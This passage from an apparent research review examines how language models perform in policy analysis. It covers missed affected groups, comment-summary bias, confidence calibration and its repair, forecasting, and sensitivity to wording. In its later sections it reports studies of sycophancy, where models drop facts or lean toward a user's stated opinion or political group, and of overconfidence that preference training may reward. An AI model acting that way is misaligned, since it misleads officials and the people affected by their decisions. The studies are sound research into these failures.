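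The rows with past cases show the same problem. Le and colleagues looked up the 15 most similar earlier policies and told the large models which groups those had most often affected. F1 rose slightly for both models, but the share of affected groups that DeepSeek-V3 missed rose from 31 to 48 per cent. The scores imply that it went from naming about 2.5 groups for every one on the answer key to about 1.5. An official who gives a model old impact analyses may likewise get a shorter list that misses more of the affected groups.

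In another test with 34 narrower roles, Le and colleagues compared asking about all the roles in one prompt with having the model adopt each role as a separate persona, such as a chipmaker or an AI laboratory. The single prompt scored 0.05 to 0.14 higher for finding the affected roles, and letting the personas read one another's answers barely helped. Describing what each role wants and fears lowered DeepSeek-V3's score for direction from 0.61 to 0.45 but helped GPT-3.5.

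The answer key is uncertain. Two people independently labelled the effect of a policy on an organisation as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain for 90 policy-organisation pairs, and agreed on 65 (72.2 per cent). Only two of the 25 disagreements were between benefit and harm. In the other 23, at least one person chose neutral or uncertain. People also seem to find it harder to say whether a policy affects someone than whether the effect is good or bad.

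That check covered only cases that people had researched. The answer key for the 12 categories mixes such cases with automatic labels, including some that another model extracted from expert analyses. The fine-tuned model was trained on labels from the same mixture, so it may have partly learned how the labels were made, which would give it an advantage over the large models.

Automatic labels can also hide losers. In a test on named companies and other organisations, about 95 per cent of the 2,005 automatically collected training examples recorded a benefit. Training on them raised the small model's score for direction from 0.61 to just 0.62, while training on 192 cases researched by a person raised it to 0.67. A department that wants a model to recognise losers would probably do better to have officials check 200 old cases than to collect thousands automatically.

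### When a model summarises the comments

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether a model's summary of a comment depends on who wrote it. They removed any clues to the author from 182 comments on two environmental rulemakings, then added a name and one of two jobs, street vendor or financial analyst. The 16 names suggested different combinations of race and gender, and pairing each name with each job made 32 identities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every version.

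Only the commenter's job made a consistent difference. Summaries of the street vendor's comments were about 1 per cent less similar in meaning to the original than summaries of the financial analyst's identical comments, and their language was 0.7 of a school grade simpler. All eight models showed the gap in meaning, which was largest for Anthropic's models (about 1.3 per cent) and smallest for Google's (about 0.9 per cent). Gender had no effect. The apparent effects of race depended on the names used and disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt.

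An average of 1 per cent is small and typically meant minor rephrasing, but it can include a few serious failures. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no author, but when the same text was attributed to a "street vendor", the model wrote only that it contained no further substantive feedback. Kim and colleagues measured similarity with software and did not ask people whether the summaries kept the arguments, so the study can't show how often a summary loses one.

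As a precaution, an agency could run the model on a sample of comments with and without the commenter's job, and have an official read the pairs whose outputs differ most. This would be better than removing names and jobs from every comment, because a job can be part of the evidence. For a rule on cash payments, for example, it is relevant that a commenter sells food on the street.

When Kim and colleagues added spelling and grammar mistakes to weaker comments, the models' summaries hardly changed, but comments with stronger arguments and clearer structure got more faithful summaries. People who are not used to writing to governments can therefore benefit from a model's help with argument and structure.

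Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested this kind of help in *Whose voice counts?* by asking people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. People at every level of education found the task easier with the model, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher. Participants who used the model did not report understanding the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

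The help didn't benefit less-educated people more than others, so it did not close the gap in quality. It could still matter if officials take seriously only comments that meet some standard. If that standard is 6 out of 10, and one group averages 5 and another 7, an extra point for everyone raises the first group's average to 6. But assisted comments might drift towards the procedural style that Spangher and colleagues found. A passenger's letter might then get a higher rating but no longer mention the evening she was left at the bus stop. Neither study tested whether this drift happens.

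### Matching the government's own reasons

A model can score well on a test that uses official justifications as the answer key and still leave out every loser. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write a justification for each. Another model then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the official one.

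Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, and three Llama models averaged 3.75 to 4.0. The models did best on procedural changes and on laws that implement European Union directives, which follow familiar templates. They did worst on proposals with particular political origins, such as one that set aside money for a specific religious institution. For these, they wrote plausible reasons that were not the real ones. Haiku was better at finding the right kinds of argument than at getting facts right, and it sometimes gave wrong dates or invented article numbers.

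The scores probably overstate how well the models did. The judge never gave a score below 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher. The three highest-scoring models wrote roughly twice as much as the others.

More importantly, an official justification is the government's case for its own law. A model that repeated it perfectly would score 5 out of 5 even if the justification mentioned no one who would be worse off. GPT-5 mini scored 4.63 on this test, but only about a fifth of its claims in DOCKETBench matched a real commenter's. The two results aren't directly comparable because the scales, countries and judges differ, but they fit the suspicion that models are better at writing the case for a policy than at anticipating what the people affected will say about it.

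### People who never comment

Suppose a council is deciding whether to allow houses on a flood plain. Landowners, builders and neighbours can write in, but the people who will buy the houses in ten years can't, because they don't yet know they will live there. If a model mentioned these future buyers, its precision score on DOCKETBench would fall unless somebody else had already made the point on their behalf.

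Other affected people could comment but don't. DOCKETBench excludes rules that drew no comments, and silent groups may be especially common among the people those rules affect. PolicyCast does not depend on comments, but its categories come from what researchers, analysts and official records already mention. In the Romanian study, the government chose which effects to record.

Researchers could build a fairer answer key from the outcomes of past decisions. For a flood plain where building began in 2005, they could use insurance claims, council records and interviews to list who had lost by 2025. They could then give a model, and experienced planners for comparison, only the documents the council had in 2005. The place would have to be obscure, because a model trained on accounts of the floods could name the losers without predicting them.

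## Measurements of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A model that has found the right groups still has to predict what will happen to them. Suppose its briefing on cash fares gives a 90 per cent chance that fewer than 20,000 people will stop using the buses. One outcome can't show whether that figure was right, so researchers check a model's calibration over many statements.

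### Calibration error and the Brier score

If a model makes ten statements at 90 per cent confidence and seven are true, its calibration gap is 0.20, the difference between its confidence (0.90) and its accuracy (0.70). When confidence varies, researchers sort the statements into bands, such as 80 to 90 per cent, find the gap in each band and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more statements. They call the result the expected calibration error. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

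The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model gives ten statements a probability of 90 per cent and seven are true, each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. A model that gave every statement a probability of 50 per cent would get the same score.

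| Confidence in the ten statements | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five true ones, 40% for the other five (two of them true) | 0 | 0.12 |
| 100% for the seven true ones, 0% for the three false ones | 0 | 0 |

Stating 70 per cent every time closes the gap, but gives the reader no hint about which three statements are false. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula behind these scores:

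Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap, which is 0.04 when the model states 90 per cent for every statement. Resolution measures how well the model separates likely statements from unlikely ones. It is zero if every statement gets the same percentage, and 0.09 for the model that divides them into two groups of five. Uncertainty depends only on the share of statements that are true, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. Adjusting the percentages can remove the 0.04 from the score, but only better information about individual statements can bring the score below 0.21.

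*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach zero calibration error by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A minister can therefore have a perfectly calibrated adviser and still have little idea what will happen. For this reason, many studies add a ranking score (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

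### Ways to get a confidence figure

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities work fairly well when the model only has to pick the letter of an answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions. Before they were trained to act as assistants, the models had calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.10.

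For written answers, token probabilities can be far off. In Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the error was between 0.68 and 0.75 for small models answering maths problems. A token probability measures how likely the wording is, so if a true sentence has ten natural phrasings, each may get a low probability. Officials also often can't see a commercial chatbot's token probabilities.

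Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is called verbalized confidence. They can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these methods on 99 trivia questions, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash. They also tried asking each model, in a separate request, for the probability that its earlier answer was true.

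| Method | Sonnet 5: calibration error | Ranking | DeepSeek: calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Probability asked for afterwards | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

The simplest method did best on calibration for both models. Agreement between repeated answers did worse at ranking because a model can repeat the same mistake. All three extra answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. If an official asks a question about cash payers four times and gets the same figure each time, that is weak evidence that the figure is right.

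These results are encouraging for current models, but the samples are small, with eight or nine errors each. The models' stated percentages also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a probability, 4 to 9 per cent of the answers crossed an 80 per cent threshold. If a department has staff check every claim rated below 80 per cent, some claims will go unchecked because of how the request was worded.

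The answer key also affected the results. Automatic scoring had marked "Hazell" wrong because the key had "James Hazell". Meyer and colleagues corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, which raised the measured accuracy of both models by several points. Marking correct answers wrong makes a model look overconfident, and an answer key for policy questions would be much harder to write.

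### Overconfidence on hard questions

In the broadest comparison, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on trivia, logic, reading and other questions. The models averaged 88 per cent confidence and 79 per cent accuracy. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, but mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence.

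To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess their age at death. The model also had to give the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chances came from American life tables. On average, the models gave a 34 per cent chance of being within one year, but the true chance was under 10 per cent. They gave an 81 per cent chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92 per cent.

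This test is unusually close to a policy forecast because no amount of study could reveal when a particular person will die. The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15. All five are from 2025, so their successors may do better still. But these results may not carry over to policy forecasts, because life tables record millions of past deaths and no similar record exists for passengers who lose the option of paying in cash.

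A harder test suggests that newer models can still be badly overconfident when they have little evidence to judge by. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a leading model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures it had selected itself. Its average estimate was 62 per cent, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10 per cent every time about 0.09.

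The estimates still contained useful information. About 71 per cent of the time, a problem that the model went on to solve had a higher estimate than one it failed. A department could use such figures to decide which of a model's claims to check first, even if printing them in a briefing would be unwise. But the conjecture study measures whether a model can predict its own success, and a model might predict other things better.

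### Own answers and internal signals

Models also state more confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six assistant models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to come from the model. The difference reached 27 points when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high" instead. The gap varied a lot between models, and was less than two points for Llama 3.1 70B when it gave percentages.

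As a simple precaution, an official could therefore paste a draft into a new conversation as if a colleague had written it, and ask there how likely each claim is to be true. This may not help with every model, because Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash were better calibrated when they gave a percentage along with the answer than when Meyer and colleagues asked for one afterwards.

One explanation for overconfidence is that a model contains information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Miao and Ungar found a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted how often a model got a new question right over 50 attempts, and another that predicted its stated confidence.

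If the model based its percentage on the same signal, the two sets of weights should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the model Miao and Ungar examined most closely. They conclude that overconfidence is a failure to report a signal already present. They tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the accuracy signal might partly reflect how hard a question looks. The signal may also be missing for policy questions, since researchers can find it only by comparing a model's answers with known correct ones.

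### How training raises confidence and how to lower it

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then, usually, on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others which found that these scoring models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. An assistant can therefore get a higher score for "ending cash fares will save £2.6 million" than for "it may save about £2.6 million", even if nobody has checked the figure.

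The results from the six models are consistent with this account. Assistant training raised their accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised their calibration error by 13.1 points. The comparison covers the models only before and after the whole process, so it can't show how much of the rise in calibration error came from training on people's preferences and how much from training on the example answers.

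One fix, called steering, changes a model's internal numbers while it produces a percentage. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy signal to estimate how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, then shifted its internal numbers along the confidence direction by the amount needed to make the stated percentage match that estimate. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted a small set of components that they found raise stated confidence in wrong answers.

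Another repair is to retrain the model with a reward for good calibration. A method that Wang and colleagues build on gives the model this reward for each answer:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

The reward is the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between that value and the model's stated confidence. A correct answer given with 90 per cent confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90 per cent gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10 per cent gets −0.01. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 70 per cent.

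The model can learn only from percentages that it sometimes produces. Wang and colleagues found that three models gave confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than one in 20 answers, so training seldom rewarded low confidence. They added an earlier stage that teaches the full range of percentages. It sets the target confidence for each attempt by averaging the model's success rate on the problem with 1 if the attempt is correct or 0 if it is wrong. If a model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 0.6, so the target is 0.8 for a correct attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one.

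| Study | Repair | Model and task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Steering | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Miao and Ungar | Steering | Mistral 7B, maths | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Miao and Ungar | Steering | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Steering | Qwen2.5 3B, trivia | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Steering | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.57 | 0.02 |
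| Wang and colleagues | Retraining | Qwen3 8B, maths | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Wang and colleagues | Retraining | Qwen3 8B, other tasks | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The improvements are large, but a low calibration error can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues reduced Llama's error to 0.02 with fairly strong steering. With weaker steering the error was 0.06, but the Brier score was better, at 0.146 instead of 0.161. The answers were the same at both settings, so the uncertainty term in the Brier score was also the same. The stronger setting must therefore have lost resolution, meaning that the percentages for correct and wrong answers were more similar.

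Retraining doesn't always work or carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained their model on maths, and its remaining error was twice as large on other tasks. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli set out in advance how a small Google model would learn from its own success rates. The plan left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the model became slightly worse at ranking its answers. When Cacioli put those questions back, the ranking score rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but the model almost always stated its confidence as either 5 or 95 per cent, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The answers marked 95 per cent were right 77 per cent of the time.

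Governments that run open-weight models could use either repair, but an official with an ordinary chatbot subscription has to rely on the developer.

### Briefings with dozens of claims

If a briefing makes 40 factual claims and gives one confidence percentage at the end, the minister can't tell which claims to doubt. Even if each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true and errors are independent, two claims will be false on average, and the chance that all 40 are true is about 13 per cent. But errors in real briefings are often connected. If the survey behind the figure of 60,000 cash payers is wrong, every claim about their losses is wrong too.

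Early work on long answers tried to express uncertainty in the prose. In 2024 Neil Band and colleagues introduced "linguistic calibration", which trains a model to write long passages whose expressions of doubt help readers make decisions. A model trained this way might write that operators will probably save money but that the effect on older passengers is unclear. In 2025 a method called LoVeC used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to train a model to add a confidence score to each statement.

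Meyer and colleagues tried the same format with DeepSeek Flash, without special training. The model wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92 per cent for the supported claims and 83 per cent for the contradicted ones. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90 per cent, so a reader who checked only claims below that level would have missed it.

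Five false claims are too few to measure calibration. The study also shows that checking claims is hard to automate. Claude Sonnet 5 first labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers reviewed those labels by hand and overturned 15. A department that used one model to check another's briefing would need a person to review any claims labelled as contradicted.

An official who has time to check only ten of a briefing's 40 claims can sensibly use the confidence scores to choose where to start. The scores don't reveal omissions, though. If the briefing never mentions children without bank cards, it contains no claim about them to score, and every claim it does make can still be perfectly calibrated.

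### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is closer to policy work than answering trivia questions is, because the model has to predict something that hasn't happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of predicting, on 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter would be higher than the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on 13 August. Researchers can still put such questions to a model after the answer is published, if its training data ends before the date of the question and it can't look up later news.

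The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion on another benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

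The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, and people took the top four individual places. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, developers enter their own bots to compete for prizes, while Metaculus ranks major AI models separately, using one fixed prompt. A minister's office that types a question into a chatbot may get worse forecasts, because it is using an ordinary model rather than a bot built for forecasting.

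A good overall score also doesn't show that a bot's 90 per cent forecasts come true nine times in ten, because scores also depend on how well the bot separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) measures calibration separately for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model about a year old, which used background research gathered by GPT-5. Its Brier score was 0.134, of which 0.013 came from miscalibration. The square root of 0.013 is about 0.11, so its probabilities were typically off by about 11 percentage points. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.121. Most of the remaining error came from not knowing which events would happen.

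Older models compared less well with human forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 on 568 questions, compared with 0.08 for a community of human forecasters. When the models gave a probability of around 50 per cent, the event usually happened less than half the time. The questions differ from those put to Gemini 3 Pro, so we can't tell from these scores how much calibration has improved. Published calibration figures for the strongest models of late 2026 seem to be scarce, although their forecasting scores get a lot of attention.

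### Policies that nobody adopts

A minister deciding whether to end cash fares needs to forecast how many people will use the buses if she ends them and how many if she keeps them. She can only ever check the forecast for the option she chooses. If she keeps cash, nobody will find out how many passengers she would have lost by ending it. If she ends it and 20,000 people stop travelling, some of them might have stopped anyway.

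*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) separates ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. A better test was under way.

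Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because places that adopt a policy may differ from places that don't. Imagine 100 regions, half of which have bus networks already in decline. Operators of declining networks are keener to save money, so more of them end cash fares. Suppose ending cash fares has no effect on passenger numbers.

| Network | Ended cash | Lost passengers | Kept cash | Lost passengers |
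|---|---|---|---|---|
| In decline | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Steady | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All regions | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

A model could forecast a 68 per cent chance of losing passengers if a region ends cash fares and 32 per cent if it keeps them. Both forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, but a minister would be wrong to read the difference as the effect of the policy. In this example, when declining and steady networks are considered separately, the chance of losing passengers is the same with or without cash fares. Alexander suggests that AI could make such comparisons using many more variables than people can handle. This works only if the important variables are included, and he knows of no studies of how well it works.

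Researchers can check causal forecasts in settings where they can replay events. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the computer strategy game Freeciv, where it can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Governments can sometimes approximate this with a randomised pilot. If a region ends cash fares on 20 of 40 similar routes, chosen at random, officials can measure the difference between the two groups and compare it with a model's forecast. With forecasts from many pilots, they could calculate a calibration error.

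Scoring forecasts only for policies that governments adopt is easier, but it may make a model look better or worse than it is. Ministers sometimes drop a proposal because they have information the model lacks, for example that a union will refuse to cooperate. The model's worst forecasts might then never be tested.

Good results on ordinary questions may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar ones. Alexander reports that people and AI systems with excellent forecasting records have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts don't think this points to a special problem. One surprising outcome would prove little, but several errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters can be well calibrated in general and still be badly wrong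 about one subject, and a new policy may be such a subject.

### When a probability hides a disagreement

Suppose experts disagree about why 60,000 passengers pay in cash. Some think most own a bank card and use cash out of habit. If so, there is a 10 per cent chance that more than 20,000 will stop using the buses. Others think most have no card, which would make the chance 90 per cent. A model that finds both views equally plausible could average the two chances and report 50 per cent.

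The model would also give 50 per cent for a coin toss, but the minister should treat the two cases differently. A survey of cash payers would move the forecast close to 10 or 90 per cent, while no research can improve a forecast of a fair coin. The average also depends on how much weight each group of experts gets. Nobody can check those weights against a record of similar disputes, and if the model chose them, the minister may not know they exist.

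A more useful sentence would be "between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on whether most cash payers already own a card". It identifies the disagreement and the fact that would settle it. The minister can still decide without a single probability by using a rule such as minimax regret. The model should include both views even if she also asks for its best estimate. People who defend giving one figure usually argue that she has to act anyway and that any choice implies some view of the odds, which is a fair reason to let her ask for that estimate as well.

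A model should give a reason like this for each end of a range, because a wide enough range can never be wrong. A model that answered "between 0 and 100 per cent" to every question could never be blamed for an error, but its answers would be no help.

Sometimes experts can't agree even on a range, and a model can honestly say only something like "nobody has counted how many cash payers own a card". Calibration tests have no obvious way to score such a statement. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which models had written things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan included no rule for marking them. But an official can quickly check the statement about cards by looking for a survey that has counted the cash payers who own one.

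## Tests of how wording and framing change models' policy analysis

Even a well-calibrated answer about cash fares is less useful if a colleague who worded the question differently would have got a different answer. An official who asks why the region should end cash fares may read less about the losers than one who asks whether it should. If an official pastes in a letter about the plan, the model may judge it differently depending on whether she attributes it to a bus operator or to a charity for older people. If she asks for a summary of a trial in one town, the model may turn "120 of the 2,000 passengers stopped travelling" into the general claim that "ending cash fares drives passengers away".

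The user's wording, the name on a text or the model's own summary changes what the minister reads, even though the facts are the same. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, and many of their tests were not about policy.

### Requests that reveal the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's views. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 450 dilemmas about US policy. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air quality standards are followed by 22 per cent more investment in renewable energy projects and a 12 per cent rise in manufacturers' compliance costs.

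Thirteen models commented on each item. In some versions the user gave an opinion, and in others the prompt described the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, then checked the comments for bias.

| What the prompt revealed about the user | Comment left out one side's facts | Comment ignored trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
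| Political group | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

An official who mentions that her minister favours ending cash fares may therefore get a briefing that leaves out more of the case against it. Keeping the minister's opinion out of the request may not be enough, because all 13 models also shifted towards the views they associated with the user's group. The models that shifted most with a group label were often among those that shifted least with a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5, for example, shifted strongly with the group label but moved slightly against the user's stated opinion.

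These percentages may be too high for ordinary briefings, because the prompt asked for an opinion on the news in at most 200 words. A request for options and their effects does less to prompt a model to take sides. The judges were also imperfect, as their ratings of political lean on 100 responses had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A model that can search for evidence may still fail to correct an official who is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents so that models couldn't answer from memory. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 42 to 44 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers detected no fall for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

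The errors had different causes in different models. When the prompt included the wrong suggestion, the GPT-5.6 models were much less likely to find any document that contradicted it. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Telling a model to look for opposing evidence therefore may not prevent these errors. In some of Xiao and Yu's trials, models opened such documents more often but became less accurate.

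Moving a misleading document above a correct one in the search results also made nine of the ten models clearly more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. The test allowed only three searches or document openings, which made the top result more important. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. An official with a few short sources may therefore do better to paste them all in than to let the model choose which to open, though the test documents were typically under 20 words long and hers will be longer.

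### Questions that mean the same thing

A question can influence a model by suggesting its own answer, even when the user expresses no opinion. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 756 situations from law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model might be asked whether this is a question about courts, or be asked the negated version, "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the paper's illustration, the model contradicts itself by answering yes to both.

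The benchmark, FramingQA, has either about 63 yes/no questions or about 33 multiple-choice questions for each situation. Nine open-weight models averaged 52 to 61 per cent on the yes/no questions and 48 to 60 per cent on the multiple-choice ones. No model answered every yes/no question correctly for any situation. The models answered every multiple-choice question correctly for 1 to 35 per cent of situations.

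The score of zero sounds worse than it is, because a model passes a situation only if it answers all 63 questions correctly. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each question right would still fail nearly half of the situations if its errors were independent. The yes/no averages are also low, given that a model that always answered yes would get half the questions right.

The multiple-choice results are more useful to someone writing a request. The models' accuracy ranged from 28 to 61 per cent when a question suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason, and from 67 to 85 per cent when a neutral question came with a misleading detail. The models did worse on neutral questions without a detail than on those with one, so the misleading details may also have contained useful clues. Still, an official would probably do better to ask "What would happen to people who pay in cash?"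 than "Most cash payers have a card, don't they?"

Wording has a much larger effect in Wang and Zhang (2026), *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, which covers 82 models from 11 families. Each model voted in a hypothetical scenario where everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One version of the prompt opens with the safety of choosing A, and the other states that everyone will live if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4 per cent of runs with the first wording and 69 per cent with the second.

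Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but the second never states outright that people who choose A are safe, so some of the shift may be a response to missing information. The shift also varied by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35 per cent. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found, in a different test, that DeepSeek models' attitude to risk did not change between descriptions of gains and losses.

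*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) examined whether wording changes how fairly a model treats different groups. One of its three benchmarks asks which of two people fits a description when the text gives no way to tell, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Across eight models, answers relied on stereotypes about twice as much when the description was negative as when it was positive or neutral. On a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people, Google's Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when a yes would help the person, but favoured men when the question was reversed.

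The paper's fix, also called DeFrame, calls the model four times. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On the benchmark about descriptions, this reduced the gap between wordings by 92 per cent on average.

Simply asking for a revision achieved part of this, but not reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, revision alone cut the gap on questions about disability from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method cut it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5.

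An official could adapt the method by asking a model for the effects of ending cash fares and, separately, of keeping them, then having it reconcile the two answers. The study did not test this on policy questions, though, and consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the benchmark about descriptions, but it would be useless to a minister who needs to know what the operators' survey found.

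### The name on a text

Officials often ask a model to assess other people's writing, such as a consultation response or a think tank's proposal. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether the stated author affects the assessment. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model) write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including healthcare systems, lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, or an AI model.

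When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points over all topics and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those subjects, it fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 3 for o3-mini and about 5 for Mistral, though Mistral's fall could have been due to chance.

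In one example, Grok 2 gave 95 per cent agreement to a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare when the statement was attributed to "a person", but zero when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". The model's explanation was that the proposal did not match the American system. Such extreme cases are not typical, and the researchers saw no bias against Chinese authors on environmental topics.

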